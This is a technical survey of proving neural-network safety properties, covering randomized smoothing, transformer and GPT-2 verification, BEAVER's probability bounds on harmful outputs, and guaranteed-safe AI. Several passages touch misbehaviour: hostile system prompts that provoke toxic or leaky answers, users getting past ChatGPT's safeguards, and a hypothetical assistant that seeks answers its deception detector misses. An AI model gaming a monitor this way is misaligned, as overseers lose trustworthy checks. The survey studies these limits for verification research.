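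The verifier matters much less at 8/255 than at 2/255. It timed out on only 1.34% of images for the standard-width network, so even a perfect verifier could not raise that network's certified accuracy above 36.83%. Better verifiers could still add several percentage points at 2/255, but progress at 8/255 requires more robust networks.

Giving verifiers more time takes a lot of compute and raises certified accuracy only slightly. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the Pareto fronts did not change. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. They want researchers to aim for networks that can be verified quickly instead of using longer time limits to certify a few more images. The simplest precaution for a milestone is to report accuracy under attack next to certified accuracy, so that readers can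 see how many images remain undecided.

### A guarantee from random noise

Complete verifiers have to reason about every layer of a network. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. Cohen and colleagues proved the certified radius that is now standard.

Take any classifier f. To classify an image x, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, ask f for its answer, and repeat many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the answer that f gives most often. Suppose f gives the most common answer, A, with probability p_A, and gives the runner-up, B, with probability p_B. Then g returns A for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

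R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable is below 2.33 in 99% of cases.

To derive the formula, suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, so f receives a slightly different mix of inputs. We know only how often f outputs A and B on the original cloud, so the proof has to allow for the worst classifier that fits those two probabilities.

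That classifier separates its answers by flat boundaries at right angles to the attacker's direction. It answers A on the side that the cloud is leaving and B on the far side that the cloud is approaching, so every step costs A as much probability as possible and gains B as much as possible. Along the attacker's direction, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional normal distribution. A's boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of the original image. After the move it is d closer, so the probability of A falls to

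Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of B rises to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ).

A remains more likely than B as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ. Solving for d gives d < R. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If f is less consistent, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius falls to 0.64.

The proof makes no assumption about f, so it works for networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond R.

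The classifier still has to cope with noise. If it can't, the radius will be small or the answer will be wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for a related kind of noise on CIFAR-10. At a small radius, one smoothing method certified 55.7% of images when the underlying network had trained on noisy images, but 10.6% with ordinary training, which is about what guessing would achieve with ten classes.

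### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so smoothing estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input to identify the likely top class and 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on that class's probability. It then assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer. If the true probability of A is p, all n samples return A with probability pⁿ. To keep the chance of a false certificate at or below 0.001, the procedure can then claim only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000, this bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would raise the radius only to about 4.3σ.

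Adding more noise increases the largest radius that can be certified but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The classifier they used at radius 0.5 had a standard accuracy of 67%, and the one they used at 3.0 had 44%. Their table lists σ = 0.5 for the result at 2.0, but the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.9, so the 19% probably belongs to the classifier with σ = 1.

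These percentages come from 500 test images, so the 49% is uncertain by about four points either way. Each image took 110 seconds on the GPU used.

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, not the network f, so an engineer who certifies g and then deploys f has no guarantee. A real system also can't compute g exactly and has to estimate its answer from a limited number of samples. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns no answer when the vote among those samples is too close. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and returned no answer in 12% of cases. With 10,000 samples, that fell to 1%.

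An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which may leave A barely ahead of B, so that the system usually declines to answer. The theorem still holds, because g's answer has not changed. Declining to answer may not matter for a photo-sorting service, but a vehicle still has to act when it gets no answer about the object ahead.

### Newer results on ImageNet

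In 2019 smoothing was the only certified method that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. The strongest smoothing systems now use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification. This improves p_A, but running a second large network on every noisy copy is slow. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than these systems on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy is lower than theirs but higher than that of the other methods in the comparison.

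*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports a much larger improvement. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 3.0 under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of all the changes), it reports 81.0% certified accuracy, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. It also reports gains on ImageNet and cuts certification time by nearly a factor of ten. To save samples, it calculates how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. Unless the calculation also bounds the approximation error, the radius holds for the linear model but may be too large for the network, so these percentages are not directly comparable with those from Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

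*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) provides deterministic certificates on ImageNet too. It uses the Lipschitz approach, which needs a limit on how fast the winning class's lead can change. The usual way to get this limit is to multiply the limits for each layer. If each of 20 layers could stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the product would be about 3,300, and the certified radius would be too small to be useful.

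LipNeXt keeps the product at 1. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their input without changing distances. It moves information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting values sideways, because Hu and colleagues proved that a common type of image filter can preserve distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Training keeps the matrices orthogonal at every step, which used to be too slow for large networks.

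Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues trained versions with one to two billion and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Certifying an image takes little more computation than running the network once, with no search or sampling. This is an advance in scale, but it doesn't help certify large existing networks that weren't designed this way from the start.

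### Are small changes the right threat?

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected that research on small perturbations had little to do with security, because real attackers are not limited to them. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down, and gains nothing by keeping every pixel within 8/255 of its original value.

The sizes of the certified regions support this objection. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 changes each number by about two thirds of one brightness step. If moving the camera slightly changes the values by 5 steps on average (as a root mean square), the ℓ2 distance is about 7.6. This is far outside any radius in Cohen and colleagues' results, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

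The mathematics determines the shape of these regions more than any study of attackers does. When smoothing uses Gaussian noise and nothing more is known about the classifier, the certified set is exactly an ℓ2 ball. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, describes smoothing guarantees as covering additive perturbations. A rotated or cropped photograph is covered only if the pixel changes fit inside the ball. In the ACAS Xu properties, by contrast, the limits on distance and speed describe situations in which the system must behave correctly.

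Defenders of norm balls reply that a problem this simple is a necessary first step. If researchers cannot prove that a classifier ignores changes of 8/255, they have little hope of proving that it withstands an attacker who can make those changes and many others. The problem also has an exact definition, which lets researchers compare methods and notice when a defence does not work. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks broke many earlier defences that had no proof.

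This reply justifies studying the problem, but it gives less support to using certified accuracy as a measure of security. A proof of robustness in a small region does not establish robustness in a larger one. Handling small perturbations is also a necessary step only for defending against threats that include them. An attacker who can repaint a sign but cannot alter the digital image may never produce the changes that a norm ball allows.

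The best evidence for the defenders would be methods developed on norm balls that later prove more realistic properties. VNN-COMP has some examples. In one benchmark, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier must show that a classifier labels all of them correctly. The proof then covers a recognisable kind of distortion, to the extent that the generative network reproduces it faithfully. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. This is much closer to what a robot would face, but the example movements given by Ladner and colleagues are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees.

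## Can these methods prove anything about large language models?

A large language model is a transformer, a type of network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Two VNN-COMP benchmarks are relevant to such models. One contains small transformers that classify images, and the other contains small sentence classifiers.

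The vision transformers, with two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters, are much smaller than even the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve layers and 124 million parameters. They cut a 32 × 32 image into 4 or 16 patches and treat each patch as a token. Ladner and colleagues list their accuracy on unaltered images as about 60% and 62%. The property to verify is local robustness at a radius of 1/255, with a time limit of 100 seconds.

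The proposers kept the networks small and also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification easier. Layer normalisation, which standard transformers use, divides each token's numbers by their standard deviation, so a verifier has to bound a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on the input. After training, batch normalisation divides by fixed constants, so the verifier can treat it as another linear layer.

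In safeNLP, the sentence benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that represents it. A small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the embedding. The proof covers only this small network, not the transformer that produces the embeddings. If the embedding of a dangerous request falls outside every verified set, the proof does not apply to that request.

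### From sentences to boxes

Every point in a small box around an image is at least roughly an image, but sentences are separate points in embedding space, and most of the space between them corresponds to no text. A counterexample on safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers, and the benchmark does not require it to be the embedding of any sentence. Some of the 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found may therefore be inputs that can never occur.

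A box can also leave out sentences it should cover. Suppose that a paraphrase of a request lies at distance 0.6 from the original, and a request with the opposite meaning lies at 0.4. A box with radius 0.5 around the original contains the opposite request but not the paraphrase. Changing the radius would not help, because any box large enough to contain the paraphrase also contains the opposite request.

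Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, use the term "embedding gap" for the missing link between a property people care about and one that a verifier accepts. In their example, a network steers a car in a crosswind. The property people care about is that the car stays on the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. An ordinary mathematical proof reduces this to a condition on the network. When the current and previous sensor readings, x and y, are both between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output must differ from y − 2x by less than 1.25.

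The network, however, takes rescaled inputs, x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (y + 4)/8. If z is its output, the verifier has to prove that

2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + z < 5.25

whenever x₀ and x₁ lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Few people could tell from this formula that it concerns a car. A complete guarantee needs a proof that the network satisfies the formula, a proof that the formula implies the condition on sensor readings, and a proof that the condition keeps the car on the road. Neural network verifiers can supply the proof about the network, and proof assistants the one about the road. Daggitt and colleagues argue that neither suits the step in between, and they are developing a specification language, Vehicle, that does the translation automatically.

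The translation is only a change of units for the car, but the embedding for text comes from a trained model, and nobody has a formula for "every way of making this request". Researchers have instead built input sets from lists of words. *NLP Verification* (2024) reviews work that includes text classifiers certified against word substitutions. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) take the embeddings of each word's synonyms and form their convex hull, the smallest set that contains them and everything between them. A ten-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million, and one such set covers them all. The set also contains points between words that no text produces, and it leaves out paraphrases that reorder the sentence.

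### Why attention loosens the bounds

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. Token i gives token j the score

aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d,

where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function then turns token i's scores into weights,

wᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / (exp(aᵢ₁) + exp(aᵢ₂) + …),

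which are positive and add up to 1. The output for token i is the average of all the values, with these weights.

Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas a neuron in a ReLU network multiplies them by fixed weights. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) singles out these products of uncertain numbers as a reason that transformers are so hard to verify. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes new linear bounds for them.

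Suppose one entry of a query is 1 + x and the matching entry of a key is 1 − x, with x between −0.5 and 0.5. Each entry lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so interval arithmetic puts their product between 0.25 and 2.25. The product is 1 − x², which stays between 0.75 and 1. The computed interval is eight times as wide as it needs to be because interval arithmetic treats the two entries as independent, even though both depend on x.

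Linear bounds lose precision too. If q is at least l and k is at least m, then (q − l)(k − m) is never negative, and therefore

qk ≥ mq + lk − lm.

The right-hand side is linear in q and k, as the verifier needs, but it falls short of the true product by (q − l)(k − m). Doubling the ranges of both q and k quadruples the largest possible shortfall. Each attention score in GPT-2 is a sum of 64 such products.

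Softmax also loosens the bounds a verifier can compute. If two tokens always have equal scores, their weights are always 0.5, even when the scores vary between −1 and 1. A verifier that keeps a separate interval for each score has to allow for one being −1 while the other is 1, so it can only place each weight between 0.12 and 0.88.

Separate intervals also ignore the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose a verifier has these limits for three tokens and wants to prove that the first always receives the most attention:

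| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The limits alone allow tokens 1 and 2 to tie at 0.45, but that would leave only 0.10 for token 3, which is below its minimum. Once the verifier also requires the three values to sum to 1, token 2 can have at most 0.35 when token 1 has 0.45, and the proof succeeds.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of lost information. Its method extends the zonotope, which *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines as a centre plus a set of vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. If a query and a key depend on the same number x, a zonotope records the connection. The extended method also allows products of these numbers, so it can represent 1 − x² exactly, and adds the rule that attention weights sum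 to 1.

The study tested whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same when every input number changes by up to 0.001. In GPT-2's first layer, its method certified this in 70.2% of cases. Random sampling and attacks found no counterexample in 72.7% of cases, which is the most any method could certify, so the method missed at most 2.5 percentage points. CROWN certified 43.5% and plain intervals 52.3%. In the second layer, the study's method certified 47.9% out of a possible 78.1%, and CROWN certified only 0.2%.

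The slack grows quickly with depth. Zhang and colleagues propagated the sets from layer to layer on a small four-layer transformer. They certified 12.5% of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth, although attacks had failed in at least 80% of cases in both. Wider models also take much longer to certify. Certifying second-layer attention took about 22 seconds per input on the smallest GPT-2, and about 45 minutes at half the radius on the next size up, which has 355 million parameters.

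### Certificates for GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues try to prove that GPT-2's most likely next token, out of a vocabulary of 50,257, stays the same for all small changes to the input embeddings. They approximate the whole network around one input by a linear function, rather than working through the layers one at a time. The approximation uses the network's Jacobian (the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input) and adds an allowance for the error. They tested 50 inputs at each maximum size of change and needed about 22 seconds per input.

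| Radius | Certified | Attack found no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The speed is remarkable for a network of this size, but the results cover very little text. In Zhang and colleagues' calibration, radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest input with a different token. The certified region therefore contains no text except the original, and running the model once on that text gives its answer.

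The certificates are also not quite proofs, because their allowance for error is estimated from samples. For all but the 20 most likely tokens, the method requires a limit on how far GPT-2's final internal vector can move within the region. Zhang and colleagues estimated this limit by measuring the movement at 20 sampled points and multiplying the result by a safety factor. When the factor was 1.5, an attack showed that two certificates were false. Raising it to 2 removed both but lowered the share certified at the largest radius from 54% to 40%.

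Further attacks found no additional false certificates on GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as sound because a proven limit can serve as a fallback, but the results in the table use the sampled allowance instead. On the four-layer model, the proven limit was between 75 and 2,000 times larger than the sampled allowance, and using it would probably make most certificates impossible. The sampled allowance has no proven error rate, so these certificates are weaker than those from randomized smoothing.

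Results for the four-layer model also suggest that the allowance is sometimes too small. At a radius of 0.005, the method certified 85% of the attention patterns in the last layer, but sampling and attacks had found counterexamples for 20%. If both figures refer to the same 40 cases, at least two certificates were false.

Certificates for GPT-2's first layer do not need the sampled allowance, and they produced a more useful finding. Earlier interpretability research had identified two of the layer's twelve attention heads, which compute attention in parallel, as responding to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 60 sentences with a repeated name and confirmed the pattern in all 60 for one head and in 36 for the other. At a radius of 0.0005, they certified the attention target in all 60 sentences for the first head but in only one for the second. The two heads are therefore quite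 different, although an explanation based on single inputs had put them in the same category.

Ladner and Althoff start from real changes of wording, but verify one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They study sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's numbers as a short list of features that people can label. A safety auditor might check these features to see whether a request is about growing a pathogen. This works only if the autoencoder reproduces the layer accurately, so the property to verify is that its output stays within a distance δ of the layer's own numbers for every input in the set.

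For layer 1 of GPT-2, they verified this for some δ below 1. This is not very reassuring, because changes of wording can shift the layer's own numbers by about as much. The results were worse in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds, as in certified training, reduced the verified δ by about 90%. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed.

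The connection between the text and each layer's input set remains unproved. Ladner and Althoff run reworded sentences through GPT-2, record the numbers that arrive at a layer and use their convex hull as the set, so a wording they did not try could fall outside it. They propose closing this gap by proving that every possible output of one layer lies inside the set verified for the next. The sets they can currently handle are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6.

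Better verifiers would solve only part of the problem. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's most likely next token changed in 21% of cases. No verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases, because it doesn't. A different next token is also not always a mistake, since the model may be starting an equally good answer in another way.

### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

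In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) obtained guarantees for much larger models by asking instead how likely a model is to give an acceptable answer to a single fixed prompt. A separate program, the oracle, decides whether an answer is acceptable, for example by searching it for private email addresses.

Their verifier, also called BEAVER, builds a tree of possible answers. Running the model once on an unfinished answer gives the exact probability of every next token, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. If BEAVER has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.5 and unacceptable ones totaling 0.2, the remaining 0.3 belongs to answers it has not finished exploring. The probability of an acceptable answer is then between 0.5 and 0.8. BEAVER always extends the most likely unfinished answer, and the range is valid whenever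 it stops.

This works on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters because BEAVER only has to run the model, not bound what happens inside it. Each prompt took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues combined ordinary requests with system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They call a prompt "safe" if the model provably gives an acceptable answer at least 90% of the time, and "risky" if it provably does not. The table gives their results for 300 prompts per task.

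| Model | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model that writes insecure code in 9% of its answers would count as "safe" here, so the label is weak. BEAVER is better at exposing bad behaviour. On the toxicity task, it proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a verifier that samples answers at random, and it ran the model less than a quarter as many times.

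Risk is also easier to prove than safety. Once the first few words of an answer are toxic, the oracle rejects every continuation, so BEAVER can count the whole branch as unacceptable. It can count an answer as acceptable only after following it to the end.

That is a serious limitation because the answers in these tests were at most 32 tokens long. If a model gives its preferred token a probability of 98% at every step, the 32-token answer made of those tokens has a probability of 52%. A 500-token answer made the same way has a probability of 0.004%, so almost all the probability is spread over other answers. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows too large as answers get longer. The guarantee also depends on the oracle and on sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities.

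The same method can test whether a reasoning model's answer follows from its written reasoning. For reasoning in which the drafted code passed the security check, Wadhwa and colleagues bounded the probability that the final answer would also pass. They found that 22% of these cases were provably risky for one model and 49% for the other, and someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the danger.

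BEAVER's range for a single prompt is proven, apart from rounding errors. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled from a collection of requests and hostile system prompts. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy task are risky, meaning that the model reveals an address more than 10% of the time.

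This kind of statistical bound works well for showing that failures are common, but it is much weaker as evidence of safety. If none of 300 random prompts were risky, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of all such prompts are risky. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million prompts, or roughly 170 days on one GPU at BEAVER's speed. Even then, a service that answers a billion such prompts could still receive a thousand risky ones.

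The bound also assumes that future prompts come from the same collection, but an attacker can search for prompts outside it. In randomized smoothing, the defender draws the random noise, so the certificate covers any small change an attacker chooses. Here the random sample consists of prompts, which the attacker controls.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Verifiers usually treat a network's weights as arbitrary numbers, whereas mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what algorithm the weights carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs, then used the proofs' length to judge the explanations.

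The models studied were 151 very small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The property to be proved is a lower limit on accuracy over all 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), whereas local robustness covers only inputs near a given one.

Gross and colleagues found that the models give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The table shows how this explanation helps, with results averaged over all the models. Proof length is the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the limit.

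| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. Because softmax produces an average, a model that is right on certain simpler inputs built from the same numbers must also be right on the original input. The third proof uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. Wherever this explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case, so it guarantees a lower accuracy.

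Some of that loss is avoidable. Suppose one part of a model adds y to a score and another part subtracts it, where y is 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 − 10 = −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking worst cases. Without this step, the third proof would guarantee only 34.9%.

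Explanations can be graded by the length of the proofs they allow and the strength of the limits proved, since only a good explanation allows a short proof of a strong limit. Gross and colleagues found that proofs using more of the explanation were shorter and that, among proofs of similar length, the limit was generally stronger for models that the explanation fitted better. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used this test to compare explanations of networks trained on a problem from algebra, and its new explanation gave shorter proofs of stronger limits than earlier ones did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity at once.

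A milestone that required such a proof would be harder to meet with a trivial property, because the bound covers the whole task. A funder would have to set targets for both the guaranteed accuracy and the proof's length, since running the model on every input always gives its exact accuracy and an empty proof can guarantee 0%. The bound also applies to average accuracy, so a model proven right on 95% of inputs could still fail on the 5% that an attacker would choose.

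Nobody knows whether the method can work on large models. GPT-2 has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token inputs, too many to check one by one, so a proof would need a very good explanation of how the model works. The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identify is the small errors an explanation leaves behind. If 100 unexplained errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that they partly cancel. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the combined worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

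*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a proof could in principle use a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. Each layer can amplify the error from the previous layer, as in Lipschitz certificates, and adds new error wherever several features affect the same neuron. Gross and colleagues suggest researchers might instead assume that unexplained errors behave typically. That could make the method practical for larger models, but its results would be estimates rather than proofs.

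## Can the properties that matter be written down?

Every proof described so far starts from a precisely stated property, and nearly all of these properties concern a network's outputs. Advocates of provable safety ultimately want proofs that AI systems will not harm people. To prove this, someone has to define the harm and describe the part of the world where it could happen.

### What advocates want proved

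The most ambitious proposal is *Provably safe systems*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2023). Under this proposal, powerful hardware such as DNA synthesisers, drones and AI chips would run only programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they obey a formal specification. AI would write the programs and the proofs, people would decide on the specifications with AI's help, and a simple program would check the proofs. One existing proof checker has only 300 lines of code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" here means that the laws of physics rule out the harm, not that the evidence would persuade a judge.

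Neural network verifiers play only a small part in this plan. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because language models look too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would turn these into ordinary code. They argue that this would sacrifice little performance, since the great advantage of neural networks is in learning algorithms, not running them.

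They also call proof the only path to guaranteed control. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate it, and a superintelligent adversary may find that sequence. This is correct for a formal model of the computer, because one could in principle check every state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so a proof may exist and still be far too long for anyone to find. A system without a known proof may therefore still be safe. The argument also leaves out physical attacks, such as heating, opening or replacing the machine.

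Testing can miss faults that attackers later find, so there is a case for trying to write these properties down. The case that nothing else can work is weaker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better theory cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers achieved this with approximate models and generous safety margins, not proofs.

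### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple's 16 co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, who also worked on the first ACAS Xu proofs. Their framework, guaranteed-safe AI, has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

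In its probabilistic form, the guarantee is

P(violation | system, M) ≤ δ for every world model M in a set 𝓜,

where δ is the risk that society has agreed to accept. The set 𝓜 covers uncertainty to which nobody can attach probabilities, such as what a particular person will do next. If δ is 0 and 𝓜 has one member, the guarantee is an ordinary proof about one model.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. It can prove that a car's controller always outputs "brake" when the camera image has certain features, but not that the car stops in time, which depends on the road, the tyres and the car in front.

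Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of their levels.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws; 5: none, because the property holds in every possible world |
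| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc testing | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

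On this scale, VNN-COMP measures progress on the verifier and takes the specification and world model as given. A sound "unsat" answer is at level 9, and the specifications are at level 3. There is no world model. That could count as level 0 or, more generously, as level 5, since a fact about a network's outputs is true in any environment.

Certified accuracy doesn't involve a world model either. ARCH-COMP is a partial exception because its proofs include equations for the motion of cars and aircraft, but it too supplies the equations in advance. A team that found a more faithful specification or a better world model wouldn't score higher on any of these measures, although advocates and sceptics both regard specification and world modelling as the hard parts.

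### Five numbers and a conversation

One ACAS Xu property is that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is within certain bounds. It is easy to formalise because the bounds limit five numbers and the rest of the property compares five scores. Aviation experts might dispute the limits, but two programmers given the same limits would write equivalent formulas.

"The assistant does not deceive its user" has no agreed formal statement. Each obvious attempt fails in a different way:

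- *Every sentence the assistant writes is true.* This requires a formal account of every subject a user might raise, and it still permits deception. If a buyer asks whether a used car is safe, the assistant could truthfully reply that it passed its last inspection and omit that the brakes failed yesterday.
- *The assistant never asserts what it believes to be false.* This requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a network's weights, which researchers don't have. The reply about the car would also pass.
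- *The user's beliefs are at least as accurate after the conversation as before.* This would catch the reply about the car, but it requires a model of the user's mind. It would also condemn honest advice that turns out badly, such as a well-founded forecast of a 90% chance of rain on a day that stays dry.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

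A level 4 specification would use a second network, trained to recognise deception, instead of a written definition. A verifier might then prove that this network never classifies the assistant's answers as deceptive, but the proof would cover only the network's classifications, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target. If the second network misses one deceptive answer in 10,000, an assistant that searches for persuasive answers the network will accept may find the ones it misses. A specification therefore has to be more accurate when the system it constrains is better at optimising.

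AI can help translate ordinary language into logic, but not yet reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A rule against emailing customers after 6 pm, for example, might become a valid formula that uses the server's clock instead of the customer's. The agent could then provably obey the formula and still email customers at midnight their time.

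*Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents it as an advantage that a person only has to read the short specification and judge whether it states the right property, while a computer checks the long proof. This saves work when the specification is short and readable. Daggitt and colleagues' formula for a car in a crosswind shows that a specification may be long or hard to read even when the intended property fits in one sentence.

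### Models of a world without complete rules

The most detailed critique of these proposals is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas biology and society have no complete set of rules from which to reason. Even with such rules, nobody could collect the data on starting conditions that a prover would need. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers formally verified some of its software, but they proved only that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, not that the rover would land safely.

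Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, replies that a model can be sound without being exact (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). Ammann's example is a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. It doesn't predict the temperature, but a proof can rely on it as long as the limit holds.

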